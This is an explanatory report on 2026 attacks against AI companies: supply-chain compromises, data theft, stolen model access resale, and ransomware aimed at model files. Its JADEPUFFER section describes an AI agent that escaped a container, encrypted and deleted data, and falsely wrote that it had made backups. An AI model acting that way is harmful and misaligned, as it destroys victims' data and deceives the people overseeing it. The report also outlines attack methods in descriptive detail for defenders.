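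One credential stolen through Trivy belonged to a maintainer of LiteLLM, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). LiteLLM is a free Python package that connects programs to more than 100 AI models. The group used the credential to publish two malicious versions on PyPI. The first ran its malware when a program loaded part of LiteLLM. The second ran it whenever Python started, even for programs that did not use LiteLLM.

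The two versions were online for roughly 40 minutes. The Next Web dates them to 27 March, but *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reports that LiteLLM's makers had stopped releasing new versions on 25 March because of the attack, so the earlier date must be closer. People and automated systems download LiteLLM about 97 million times a month, or roughly 90,000 times in an average 40 minutes. Many of those downloads would have been of an older version without the malware. KrebsOnSecurity reports that the security company CloudSEK found the malware had still collected secrets from more than 2,500 organisations.

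TeamPCP ran a free tool to find out which stolen keys still worked, then began exploring the victims' Amazon cloud accounts within 24 hours, according to research by the security company Wiz that Hartman summarises. A company that waited until the next day to replace its keys might already have had an intruder. TeamPCP gave some of the resources it created names like "massive-exfil", which would be easy for a defender to spot in the logs.

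At the end of March, other attackers compromised Axios, a popular JavaScript package, in an attack that Google attributed to North Korea. Nobody has established how they obtained the Axios maintainer's token, but TeamPCP's malware had been collecting tokens of that type for days. If the token came from TeamPCP, criminals had supplied a state with a way into thousands of companies. The timing and the type of token are the only evidence that it did.

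### The worm of May and the break-in at GitHub

TeamPCP automated the cycle with a worm called Shai-Hulud, which steals maintainers' credentials and adds malicious code to their packages. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that corrupted versions of TanStack, a set of tools for building websites, began appearing at about 19:20 UTC on 11 May 2026. Corrupted packages belonging to the French AI developer Mistral followed a few hours later. By the next day the worm had spread from 42 TanStack packages to at least 169 packages, according to *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026), although security companies' counts differed.

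This time the attackers hijacked the short-lived tokens that projects' release systems use and published through the normal release process, rather than just logging in with an old token, according to Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*. NewMaxx reports that corrupted packages carried valid attestations, which are signed records of where and how a package was built. An attestation can prove that a package came from the project's own release system, but not that the system was free of tampering.

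Later in May, TeamPCP broke into GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service that stores much of the world's software, after a GitHub developer installed a code-editor extension containing the group's malware. GitHub confirmed the hack, and TeamPCP claimed access to at least 3,800 of GitHub's own code repositories. News reports also linked an intrusion at Cisco to the campaign. Martin (2026), in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*, names GitHub and the European Commission among the later victims, but not Cisco.

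| When | What TeamPCP corrupted | What it gained |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Trivy, a security scanner | A LiteLLM maintainer's credentials |
| March 2026 | LiteLLM, which connects programs to AI models | Secrets from more than 2,500 organisations, by CloudSEK's count |
| 11–12 May 2026 | TanStack, then many other packages | Credentials from OpenAI; access to a developer's device at Mistral |
| May 2026 | Nx Console, a code-editor extension | About 3,800 GitHub repositories, by its own count |

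That month the worm's source code also appeared online, and TeamPCP offered $1,000 to whoever could use it to corrupt the most-downloaded packages. The security company Dataminr considered the contest a way to find recruits and buy the access they obtained. The group would pay only one $1,000 prize and could choose from everything the contestants had broken into.

### OpenAI's signing certificates

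The May attack infected two OpenAI employees' computers, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The attackers got into the internal code repositories that the two employees had access to and took what OpenAI calls "limited credential material". The company found no evidence that they had taken other code or information, reached customers' data, or altered its software. It hired an outside forensic firm and replaced every credential in the affected repositories.

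Those repositories also held the code-signing certificates for OpenAI's apps. OpenAI does not state that the attackers copied the certificates, but it replaced them as a precaution and re-signed its apps for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. Mac users had to update their apps by 12 June, when OpenAI planned to cancel the old certificate. OpenAI had seen no malware signed with any of its certificates.

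OpenAI waited a month because cancelling the certificate at once might have stopped people from installing or first opening its genuine apps. In the meantime, it arranged for Apple to refuse to notarize anything new signed with the old certificate. Notarization is Apple's process for examining and approving Mac apps, and macOS blocks apps without that approval unless the user overrides it. Nvidia had no similar safeguard for its stolen certificates in 2022.

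The infection was avoidable. After the Axios attack, OpenAI had begun setting its computers to reject packages released too recently, but the two employees' machines did not yet have the new settings. A minimum age works well against this kind of attack because malicious versions are usually taken down quickly. LiteLLM's were up for 40 minutes and Mistral's for about three hours. In late July, GitHub added a three-day wait to Dependabot, its tool for fetching updates, which would have been long enough to avoid both. However, a company may also wait three days for an urgent security fix. Waiting only works if someone else finds the malware first, but security companies now scan new releases as they appear.

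### What Mercor lost

Mercor recruits lawyers, doctors, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and investors valued the three-year-old company at $10 billion in 2025. On 31 March 2026 it became the first organisation to confirm publicly that the LiteLLM attack had led to a breach.

Mercor told Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, that it had acted promptly, and that outside investigators were at work. It did not answer questions about what the thieves had taken.

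Most of the details come from a group using the name Lapsus$, which claimed to have about 4 terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents such as passports. The attackers reportedly got in with a stolen login for Mercor's VPN. Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. The group therefore probably had some of Mercor's data, but the samples don't confirm the total.

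Australian police estimated in August 2026 that TeamPCP's malware had led to the theft of at least 300 gigabytes from more than 1,000 organisations, according to a press conference transcript in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026). That is less than a tenth of what Lapsus$ claimed to have taken from Mercor alone. The police may have left out thefts by TeamPCP's partners, or Lapsus$ may have exaggerated. Pluto Security points out that the police figures nearly match those TeamPCP gave in an interview in May, so they may not be an independent count.

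On 1 April a contractor sued Mercor in a federal court in California, seeking to represent more than 40,000 people whose names and Social Security numbers may have leaked. The complaint alleges that Mercor did not adequately protect their data. If the claims about the videos are true, someone could use a contractor's recorded interview and passport to imitate them on a video call, and the contractor can't change their face or voice the way Mercor can replace a stolen key.

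### Why a data contractor knows several developers' secrets

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, The Next Web reported, citing Wired. OpenAI was investigating but continued its projects. Google was reportedly also assessing its exposure, while Anthropic had not commented publicly by early April. The companies were more worried about what Mercor knew of their training methods than about the contractors' passports.

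A developer ordering specialised training data has to explain what it wants. If it wants a model to get better at reviewing contracts, it has to tell Mercor which kinds of contract to cover, what a good answer looks like and how to grade a poor one. Lawyers then write examples or score the model's answers according to those instructions. Anyone who reads the instructions learns where the developer thinks its model is weak and how it plans to improve it. Someone with the finished data could train another model on it.

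Mercor did such work for several competitors at once, so one intruder could have obtained instructions from all of them. The competitors could not have prevented this by securing their own networks better. A developer can split its work among contractors or hide its name from the people doing the tasks, but each contractor's managers will usually know what the data are for.

It is unclear whether any of this material leaked. Nolan said the reports that it had leaked were unconfirmed. Meta's pause shows that it took the possibility seriously, but pausing would be sensible for any company that doesn't yet know what a supplier has lost. Training instructions also lose value as developers move on to new models and methods, so they would help a competitor most in the first few months.

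### Whether this was the Lapsus$ of 2022

Nolan treats the group that claimed the Mercor theft as the original Lapsus$, which broke into Nvidia and Samsung in 2022. There is little evidence for this beyond the name. The original group went quiet after arrests that year, and Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters had already reused its name in 2025.

The new group also behaves differently. The original Lapsus$ often seemed to want attention more than money, and few people would have called it reliable in 2022. In 2026 the new group auctioned Mercor's data and worked with a partner that supplied stolen credentials. A TeamPCP member calling himself T told Yalon, in *TeamPCP Interview Transcript*, that Lapsus$ had been "very reliable".

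Anyone in the Com could have taken up the Lapsus$ name, so it is safest to treat the 2026 group as a new crew that may include some of the original members.

### Mistral's code for $25,000

Mistral's packages are software development kits, which customers install so that their own programs can use its models. Corrupting them put both Mistral and those customers at risk. The corrupted npm versions were online from 22:45 UTC on 11 May until 01:53 the next morning, according to CIRCL, a computer-security centre in Luxembourg. They did no harm because the attackers had got a file name wrong. The PyPI version stole credentials from Linux computers whenever a program loaded it.

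Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) attributes the attack to one developer's infected device and reports no effect on the company's main infrastructure. Mistral closed its investigation on 14 May, three days after the attack began.

Soon after the attack, someone using TeamPCP's name advertised about 450 of Mistral's internal repositories, roughly 5 gigabytes, on a criminal forum. The seller asked for a negotiable $25,000 and promised to sell to only one buyer. The seller also invited Mistral to buy the files and threatened to publish them for free if nobody bought them within a week, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*.

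The files supposedly covered training, fine-tuning, testing and running models. The seller listed names such as "mistral-finetune-internal" and "pfizer-rfp-2025", the second of which looks like a bid for work with the drug company Pfizer. Hackread noted that the seller had posted no samples or other proof. Plausible names are weak evidence that the files are real, although someone inventing them would have needed to know how AI companies organise their work.

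Mistral then went further than its advisory and acknowledged that the attackers had compromised a system for managing code, but it said the data did not come from its core repositories. It also said the attackers had not reached its hosted services, the user data it manages, or its research and testing environments. The two accounts are compatible, because the infected device could have held a login for the code system. But Mistral did not define "core", so outsiders can't tell whether the word covers code for fine-tuning.

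The files almost certainly did not include the weights of a large model, which take up hundreds of gigabytes. Five gigabytes divided among 450 repositories is about 11 megabytes each, a normal size for code and documents.

On 17 September, a new advertisement titled "Selling mistral.ai Source Code" appeared on a criminal forum. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported that Mistral denied a break-in, saying it had investigated and found no evidence of one. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reported that the code on offer closely resembled what had leaked in May. Mistral's denial could therefore be true even if the code was real, because someone may have been reselling the old files as new. In that case, buyers should not have relied on the promise in May to sell the code to only one buyer.

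### What the price shows

The $25,000 asking price, tiny compared with what Mistral has spent on its models, is a poor measure of what the code is worth because there were few potential buyers. A legitimate competitor would risk prosecution, and its engineers would have to hide where their ideas came from. Most criminals have no use for code that trains models. The remaining buyers had no sample to inspect and no reason to trust the promise that they alone would get the files.

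The seller also seems to have been in a hurry, since T told Yalon that the group wanted money as quickly as possible. The group may already have searched the code for passwords and keys, which are easier to use, and been selling what was left. The $25,000 may also have seemed like a lot to the group, whose alleged leader told KrebsOnSecurity that he had earned about $20,000 in total from TeamPCP and was grateful that he no longer had to choose between rent and food.

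An asking price doesn't show what anyone will pay. TeamPCP asked $50,000 for GitHub's code, or about $13 for each of roughly 4,000 repositories, compared with $56 each for Mistral's. It claimed that the highest offer for GitHub's code had reached $95,000, though a seller has good reason to invent a high bid. If the claim is true, the group had badly underestimated what buyers would pay.

Mistral's practice of publishing the weights of many of its models may have lowered the price. In autumn 2026 it released those of Mistral Large 4, its most advanced model, according to *Si Washington coupe le robinet, on fait quoi ?* (Rakt, 2026). A buyer who only wanted to run a good Mistral model could download one legally. The same kind of code might sell for more if it came from a developer that keeps its models closed, and that developer's weights would be a different product from its code.

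The $25,000 price suggests that the seller did not expect a large ransom, since Mistral could easily have afforded many times that. A crew that believed the company was desperate to keep the files private would have asked for more, as the LockBit affiliate did when he demanded $70 million from TSMC over installation settings. TeamPCP either knew that its files were not very damaging or did not know how to judge them.

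### Ties to ransomware and other crews

TeamPCP's threat to publish Mistral's code if nobody bought it was extortion, though T insisted that the group's members were not extortionists. T said the group began by encrypting victims' files but stopped because stealing data paid just as much and was faster. Europol has seen the same shift among extortion groups in general.

In March TeamPCP announced that it planned to work with ransomware and extortion groups to exploit the companies it had infected. One partner was Vect, a ransomware service that recruited affiliates. As of 1 April, Hartman knew of no confirmed attack by affiliates using Vect's ransomware. T later referred to a "Vect debacle" that had put the group off encryption. The plan worked most clearly in the Mercor theft, in which TeamPCP's malware collected the credentials and Lapsus$ handled the publicity and the sale.

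ShinyHunters was a worse partner. According to Pluto Security, it tricked TeamPCP through a chat used by Vect's operators and used credentials TeamPCP had stolen. It later broke into TeamPCP itself, read its private conversations and passed some of the material to police and researchers. Crews that share their access get paid sooner, but their partners also gain evidence they can trade.

### The arrests

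On 26 August 2026, Australian police, working with the FBI, arrested two men in Western Australia. The national broadcaster ABC identified them as Ruben Thomson, 21, and Louis Gaebler, 23. They face 14 charges between them. If convicted, Thomson could receive up to 56 years and Gaebler up to 26, according to Martin, though courts often let such sentences run at the same time. The court refused both men bail. An FBI official described Thomson as the group's alleged leader.

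The investigation had begun in April, after several security companies reported the attacks. KrebsOnSecurity worked out Thomson's identity in June, partly because someone had registered under Thomson's name on the flaw-reporting site HackerOne with a username that security firms already linked to TeamPCP. The registration was a careless mistake by a technically capable person, like Jubair's takeaway order and IntelBroker's Bitcoin wallet.

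Thomson told KrebsOnSecurity in early July that he had stopped committing crimes for TeamPCP in March, just before the LiteLLM attack, and that someone else had taken over. There is reason to doubt this, because the man arrested had used the name T in the group's chats, and in May a member called T was still discussing the GitHub hack with Yalon as the group's own work. If they are the same person, he had at least kept his ties to the group. Prosecutors also accuse Thomson of handling criminal proceeds of $100,000 or more, which is hard to reconcile with earnings of US$20,000 unless he was moving money for others.

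The police seized about 100 terabytes of data from one address and expected to identify more victims from it. They said these were the first arrests in the investigation, and that the FBI was looking at other suspects in several countries.

Other criminals can still use TeamPCP's methods. Pluto Security describes a separate group, the Miasma operators, that built its own tools from TeamPCP's published code and used them against the software company Red Hat on 1 June. It did so despite T's boast that outsiders could not reproduce TeamPCP's attacks even with the source code and an AI model to help. Pluto knows of no connection between the Miasma operators and the two men arrested. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, told KrebsOnSecurity that AI models have made it much easier to turn a published technique into a working campaign, including for people too careless to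 limit the damage.

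## Fireworks AI, stolen model access and ransomware aimed at model files

TeamPCP collected whatever credentials its malware found. Other criminals in 2026 specifically targeted access to commercial AI models, the computers that run them and the files that store them.

The largest known victim is Fireworks AI, a California company that runs open AI models for more than 10,000 customers, including the productivity-software maker Notion and the coding company Cursor. Investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July 2026. Attackers broke in twice in October 2026. Fireworks blames criminals who practise LLMjacking, which means using or reselling stolen access to AI models while the account's owner pays the bill.

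### The two break-ins at Fireworks

On 6 October Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the intruder had used them to read the settings of evaluation jobs, which customers run to test models. Those settings included keys and tokens that customers had stored with Fireworks. The company said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models or training data. It has not explained how the intruder got the credentials.

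The second break-in began on 23 October, when attackers hit a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they went through the provider to reach the machines and ran an "unauthorized workload", Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Fireworks has not disclosed what this program did. Criminals often use hijacked powerful computers to mine cryptocurrency, but Fireworks says the workload exposed more customer data, so at least part of it probably searched for files or copied them. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story, cites an unnamed person who said tens of thousands of files were involved.

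On 9 November Fireworks published a longer list of what the attackers had accessed. It included invoices, account balances and usage records, but no payment card numbers, which the company does not store. For a few customers it also included secrets, parts of datasets and incomplete model weights, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). Fireworks said it detected the second intrusion on the day it happened and had seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after 25 October.

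This is closer to a confirmed theft of weights than anything known from Mercor or Mistral. However, Fireworks describes the weights as affected, which could mean that the attackers copied them or only that they could have. Incomplete weights are probably checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Since Fireworks specialises in open models, its customers were most likely adapting a model that anyone can download, and a thief would then have a partly trained variant of it. This could still hurt the customer, because a model adapted to private data can sometimes reproduce parts of that data.

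Fireworks calls the attackers a well-known, financially motivated group but has not publicly named them. Its evidence links the group to the first break-in, and Claims Journal reports that the company gave no information about who carried out the second. The same criminals could have done both, especially if they learned from the first theft which cloud provider to attack. Stan (2026), in *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*, reports that no group has claimed the theft. An extortion crew would normally want publicity to put pressure on the victim, whereas someone reselling stolen access benefits if the victim never notices.

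### How the damage spread to customers

Uber's drivers suffered some of the best-documented harm. Uber had built a cloud storage area for Fireworks, and on 7 October an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to open it and read drivers' licence details. Uber's alerts did not go off. Fireworks had discovered the day before that its credentials were being misused, but it did not tell Uber until 9 October. A faster warning might have prevented the theft. Uber reported 7,870 affected people in Massachusetts, South Carolina and Rhode Island in its filings, and it notified people in other states without saying how many. Uber has not explained why a company that runs AI models had access to driving licences.

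Notion lost transcripts of conversations with its AI features from fewer than 1% of its customers' workspaces. Most of the transcripts could not be linked to a particular customer, according to *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026). Fireworks said it had no evidence of leaked prompts or outputs, but that statement concerned services that keep no data by default. Notion also used Fireworks to sort records of how its customers used AI, a job that may require Fireworks to store an uploaded file of conversations. Notion first heard from Fireworks on 2 November, nine days after the second break-in. It cut the connection and deleted its data from Fireworks' systems.

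The attackers got much further at Cursor. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, they obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks. David explains that the key opened a store of records of what Cursor's coding agents had done. Coding agents read files and run commands, so these records can contain any password the agents came across, and Cursor had not removed them all. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) reports that the attackers used credentials from the records to reach several internal systems and some customer data.

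One of those credentials let them tamper with Cursor's marketplace for add-ons. For about 11 hours on 29 October, the marketplace offered a malicious copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, reports that the copy tried to let the attackers log in to developers' computers remotely. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, at most 5,000 users were affected.

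The Drift attackers of 2025 had searched support tickets for passwords in the same way. AI companies' agent records now pose a similar risk, because they are useful for training and finding faults, so suppliers may ask to see them. Automatic scanning can remove most passwords before anyone shares the records. A key that worked only from Fireworks' network addresses would also have been harder for an attacker to use.

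Uber, Notion and Cursor all trace their losses to Fireworks, but David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three.

### How stolen model access makes money

A business that uses a commercial model gets an API key, a long password that its software sends with every request. The provider charges the key's account. A stolen key, like a stolen OAuth token, works without MFA.

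A thief can use the key personally or make money by reselling it. The reseller collects many stolen keys and sets up a gateway, a server that accepts requests from paying customers and forwards each one with a stolen key. Customers get answers from a real commercial model for much less than the usual price. If a victim cancels one key, the gateway switches to another. The customers may include people the provider has banned, since the provider sees only the victim's account.

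The security company Sysdig introduced the term LLMjacking in May 2024. It calculated that an attacker who used one victim's account up to its limits could run up charges of more than $46,000 a day. By 2026, Google's investigators had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and some organisations had lost up to $1 million before they cut off the access, Greig reports. The victims included financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region.

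Resellers probably earn much less than their victims lose. In early 2025 Sysdig found one that charged $30 a month. At that price, a reseller would need more than 3,300 subscribers to bring in, in a month, the $100,000 one victim lost in a day. Resellers can charge so little because they pay nothing for the computing.

Criminals in this trade have also started to specialize, as ransomware groups did. Google found that some groups focus on breaking in, then hand the access to others who resell it. This could explain why criminals would attack Fireworks, which held many customers' keys in one place.

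Microsoft brought one of the first legal cases in December 2024, when it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, alleging that they had used stolen customer keys to get into its Azure OpenAI service and resold the access with tools for evading the service's safeguards. Microsoft said buyers had used the tools to make harmful images. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, but a civil suit can't send them to prison.

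American prosecutors have had more success with the older crime of stealing computing time to mine cryptocurrency. Charles Parks, a Nebraska man, opened cloud accounts under false business names, used more than $3.5 million of computing without paying, and mined almost $1 million in cryptocurrency. He pleaded guilty in December 2024 and was sentenced in August 2025 to a year and a day in prison. Parks earned only about 28 cents for every dollar of computing he took, but he didn't need to find customers, since anyone can sell cryptocurrency on an exchange.

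A spending limit is the simplest protection against both crimes. With a limit of $5,000 a month, a stolen key can't cost its owner $100,000 in a day. But a company that has built its product on a model may set the limit very high or leave it off, since reaching it would cut off the company's customers. The company can still set an alert for sudden increases in use.

### JADEPUFFER and the lost key

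In July 2026 Sysdig reported on an attacker it calls JADEPUFFER. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes the attack as the first documented ransomware operation that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. A person presumably chose the agent's goal and started it.

The agent got in through Langflow, a free tool for building applications on language models, using a flaw that the US government had listed as under attack since May 2025. Langflow servers are attractive to attackers because they often hold keys to AI models and cloud accounts. The agent searched the Langflow server for passwords, then used that server to attack a separate database server, where it logged in as administrator with a password whose source is unknown. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records there, deleted the originals and left a ransom note.

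Sysdig believes an AI was in control, mainly because of how the attacker wrote and corrected its commands. The commands contained explanations of why each step was worth taking, which people rarely write in throwaway code. When one login failed, the attacker found the cause and issued a working 15-line correction 31 seconds later. It sent more than 600 distinct commands. A person with prepared scripts might match some of this, but would struggle to diagnose so many different errors so fast.

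Paying the ransom would probably not have helped. The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and did not save it, so nobody could decrypt the data unless the operator had kept a log of the agent's output. The agent also deleted whole databases after writing that it had backed them up elsewhere, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup.

Even the Bitcoin address in the note may have been a mistake. It is a standard example from programmers' documentation, which an AI model could have repeated from its training data, but it is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over the years. Sysdig can't tell whether the operator controls the wallet. If the operator doesn't, a victim who paid would have sent the money to a stranger.

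### ENCFORGE and its targets

Later that month JADEPUFFER returned to the same Langflow server with a better tool. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes the tool, ENCFORGE, as ransomware that looks for about 180 file types. These include the common formats for model weights and checkpoints, training datasets, and the indexes that let a model search a company's documents. They also include ordinary databases and office files, so ENCFORGE could harm companies that don't use AI.

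The choice of AI files looks deliberate. ENCFORGE lets its user add file types, and its built-in instructions give two AI formats as examples. One of these formats stores the small sets of extra weights that adapt an existing model to a new task.

ENCFORGE also fixes the earlier problem with the key. It encrypts the files with a key made for that run, then encrypts that key with a public key built into the program. Only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt the file key, so the operator can sell a victim the means of recovery, which makes a ransom demand more believable. To save time, the program encrypts only parts of each file. This suits model weights, since scrambling even a small part of a file of several hundred gigabytes can make it unusable.

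The agent's first attempt to download ENCFORGE to the server failed. The Langflow software also ran in a container, which separates a program from the rest of the computer, so the agent had to escape the container before it could encrypt everything. It spent five minutes and 24 seconds writing and revising scripts until it found a way out. It then ran a test scan, followed by the real encryption.

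The program has no networking code, so it can't send anything to the attacker, and Sysdig saw no leak site or data theft in this attack. The ransom note named no price and gave the victim seven days to get in touch, after which the operator would supposedly delete the key.

### Whether the server was a decoy

The Langflow server was very probably a honeypot, a decoy that researchers set up to record attacks, though neither report says so outright. In the first report, Clark mentions a file saved "inside the jail" and text planted for the attacker to read. Sysdig also captured the attacker's commands in unusual detail. The strongest evidence is that the server still had the same flaw when JADEPUFFER came back after Sysdig had published its findings. A real company would have had every reason to fix it by then.

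No identified victim is known to have lost a real model to ENCFORGE. The Hacker News points out that Sysdig described a single session, named no victim and did not publish how many files the program had encrypted. Sysdig takes a label in the attacker's commands as a sign of a wider campaign, but the label could simply identify the server in that session.

The database server in the first attack seems to have been real. Clark calls it a production server and, before publishing the commands, removed names that appear to identify its owner's customer databases. The evidence that JADEPUFFER harmed a real organisation is therefore much stronger than the evidence that ENCFORGE did.

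### Backups and the cost of rebuilding a model

A company with a backup of its model can restore it after an attack, although Clark writes that companies often can't restore encrypted models as they would business files. Weights are among the easiest things to back up because a finished model's weights don't change until someone trains it again, whereas even last night's copy of a customer database is out of date. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which costs about $3 a month to keep in ordinary cloud storage.

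A backup has to be stored where the attacker can't delete it. One that opens with the same cloud keys as the original gives little protection, because JADEPUFFER looks for those keys first. An offline copy, or storage that blocks deletion for a fixed period, solves this. Companies in the middle of training have more to lose, because they would have to resume from their last safely stored checkpoint. A company would be worst off if it kept its only copy of the training data on the same server as the model, because it would have to rebuild the data before retraining.

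Sysdig estimates that rebuilding a typical business's adapted model would cost $75,000 to $500,000 in computing and engineers' time. It doesn't show how it calculated this, and it sells products that detect such attacks. The range is plausible for redoing all the work of adapting an open model. For example, renting 64 AI chips for a week at $3 an hour each would cost about $32,000. Two engineers, each costing their employer $250,000 a year, would add $125,000 over three months, bringing the total to about $157,000.

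But Sysdig counts several experimental runs, and a company that still has its code, settings and data would only need to rerun the one that worked. With the same chips and two weeks of the engineers' time, that would cost about $51,000, which is below Sysdig's range. Small adaptations cost far less. The estimate also doesn't cover what the company loses while its model is unavailable, which could be more than the cost of rebuilding it.

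These figures limit the ransom an attacker can collect, because a sensible victim wouldn't pay much more than the cost of rebuilding plus the losses in the meantime. Training a frontier model costs vastly more, but its developer keeps copies of the weights on the many machines that run the model, so encrypting one copy would barely inconvenience the company.

### Which crime pays soonest

| | Effort | Speed of payment | Buyer |
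|---|---|---|---|
| Reselling model access | Low, since one working key is enough to start | Possibly within hours | Many small customers, in an existing market |
| Stealing datasets or weights from an AI platform | High, since the thief has to get deep into the company | Slow and uncertain | A specialist, or the owner as a ransom payer |
| Encrypting model files | Moderate, and falling as AI agents do more of the work | Days or weeks, if the victim pays at all | None besides the victim |

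Reselling access most clearly suits criminals who want money quickly. The seller doesn't have to negotiate with the victim or prove that stolen files are genuine, and customers can check immediately that the model responds. But the victim can cut off access by cancelling the key, so a reseller needs a steady supply of new ones, whereas someone who has copied a dataset keeps it for good.

Attackers who use ransomware against model files don't need to find a buyer, but the attack works only on companies that have a valuable model, an exposed server and no safe backup. Many small firms that have adapted an open model and put it online quickly may fit this description, though they are also the least able to pay a large ransom.

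The crimes can support each other. An AI agent that sends hundreds of commands uses a lot of paid model time, but Clark notes that an attacker with stolen access would pay almost nothing for it. That would make it worthwhile to attack even victims who are unlikely to pay. Attackers looking for keys may also find more valuable files, as they apparently did at Fireworks, where criminals seeking model access also reached some customers' weights.

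## What the attacks earned and what stopped them

Of the victims in the main cases, only Caesars and AT&T reportedly paid. A dash in the table means the attackers made no notable claim beyond what the company confirmed.

| Case | Way in | Confirmed haul | Claimed haul | Demand | Payment | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2022 | Not public | Employee logins, some proprietary data | Over 1 TB | Remove the mining limit; open-source the drivers | None known | Not public |
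| Samsung, 2022 | Not public | Some Galaxy source code | 190 GB, plus Qualcomm code | None known | None known | Not public |
| Microsoft, 2022 | One compromised account | Some source code | 37 GB | None known | None known | Staff cut off the download |
| Okta, 2022 | Support contractor's computer | Two customers' accounts viewed | – | None known | None known | Okta suspended the account |
| Twilio, 2022 | Texts linking to a fake login page | Data on 209 customers | – | None known | None known | Twilio's response, over five days |
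| Uber, 2022 | Stolen password, then repeated prompts | Slack messages, some invoice data | – | None known | None known | Uber disabled affected tools |
| Cisco, 2022 | Saved password, then calls and prompts | Employees' login data, one folder of files | – | None known | None known | Security team removed the intruder |
| Caesars, 2023 | Deceived IT support firm | Loyalty-programme database | – | About $30 million, reportedly | About $15 million, reportedly | Payment |
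| MGM, 2023 | Help-desk call, reportedly | Disruption costing about $100 million | Over 100 servers encrypted | Sum not public | None | MGM shut down its systems |
| TSMC, through Kinmax, 2023 | Supplier's test environment | Default installation settings | Passwords and ways into TSMC's network | $70 million | None known | TSMC stopped exchanging data with Kinmax |
| MSI, 2023 | Not public | An attack, extent undisclosed | 1.5 TB | $4 million, reportedly | None known | Not public |
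| AT&T, through Snowflake, 2024 | Stolen password, no MFA | Call and text records of nearly all mobile customers | – | Sum not public | About $370,000, reportedly | Payment, then arrests |
| Salesforce customers, 2025 | Phone calls, then a malicious application | Contact and customer records | Data from 39 companies | Sum not public | None known; Salesforce refused | Salesforce restricted new applications |
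| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Stolen OAuth tokens | Customer records and support cases | 1.5 billion records | Sum not public | None known | Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens |
| Mercor, 2026 | Corrupted LiteLLM package | A breach, contents undisclosed | About 4 TB | Auction, price not public | None known | Not public |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Corrupted TanStack package | A few credentials | – | None known | None known | OpenAI replaced the credentials |
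| Mistral, 2026 | Developer's infected device | Access to a code-management system | About 450 repositories | $25,000 | None known | Not public |
| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Misused credentials, then a cloud provider | Billing data; some customers' keys and partial weights affected | – | None known | None known | Fireworks detected the second intrusion the same day |
| Foxconn, November 2026 | Not public | Break-in on some servers | 30,120 files | $15 million | None known | Unresolved; deadline 19 December |

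No AI developer or chip company in the table is known to have paid. The table probably understates payments, because a company that pays quickly may keep its name off the leak site and out of the news. The size of a demand is also a poor guide to how sensitive the files were. The LockBit affiliate wanted 2,800 times as much for TSMC's installation settings as the seller wanted for Mistral's code.

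In most cases where the ending is public, the victim or a supplier stopped the attack, for example by suspending an account or shutting down systems. Arrests came later, after the attackers had taken the data.

### How much victims pay in total

Ransom payments came to about $820 million in 2025, 8% less than in 2024, according to Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026). That drop may disappear as Chainalysis identifies more of the criminals' wallets. It has already raised its 2024 total from $813 million to $892 million for this reason, and it expects the 2025 total to approach or pass $900 million. Payments still seem to be below the 2023 peak of $1.1 billion, reported in ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*.

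TRM Labs, which also traces cryptocurrency, put the 2025 total at about $850 million, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026). The two estimates are close, but both companies rely on blockchain records and could be missing the same payments. Chainalysis collects wallet addresses from ransom notes, criminal sites and the response firms that victims hire, according to the SANS Institute. It can't count a payment to a wallet that nobody has reported, so its total may omit ransoms that companies pay in secret.

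FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, uses reports from banks and other financial institutions instead. These can include payments that blockchain companies miss, but only if the institution recognises them. The dates in the reports may also differ from the dates of the attacks.

The FBI's figure for ShinyHunters, over $70 million in about nine months of 2026, equals roughly a twelfth of all the payments Chainalysis traced in 2025. That is a large amount for one crew, especially one that mostly steals data without encrypting anything.

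Victims lose far more than criminals earn. Chainalysis cites an estimate that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover caused $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times the total ransom payments Chainalysis traced that year.

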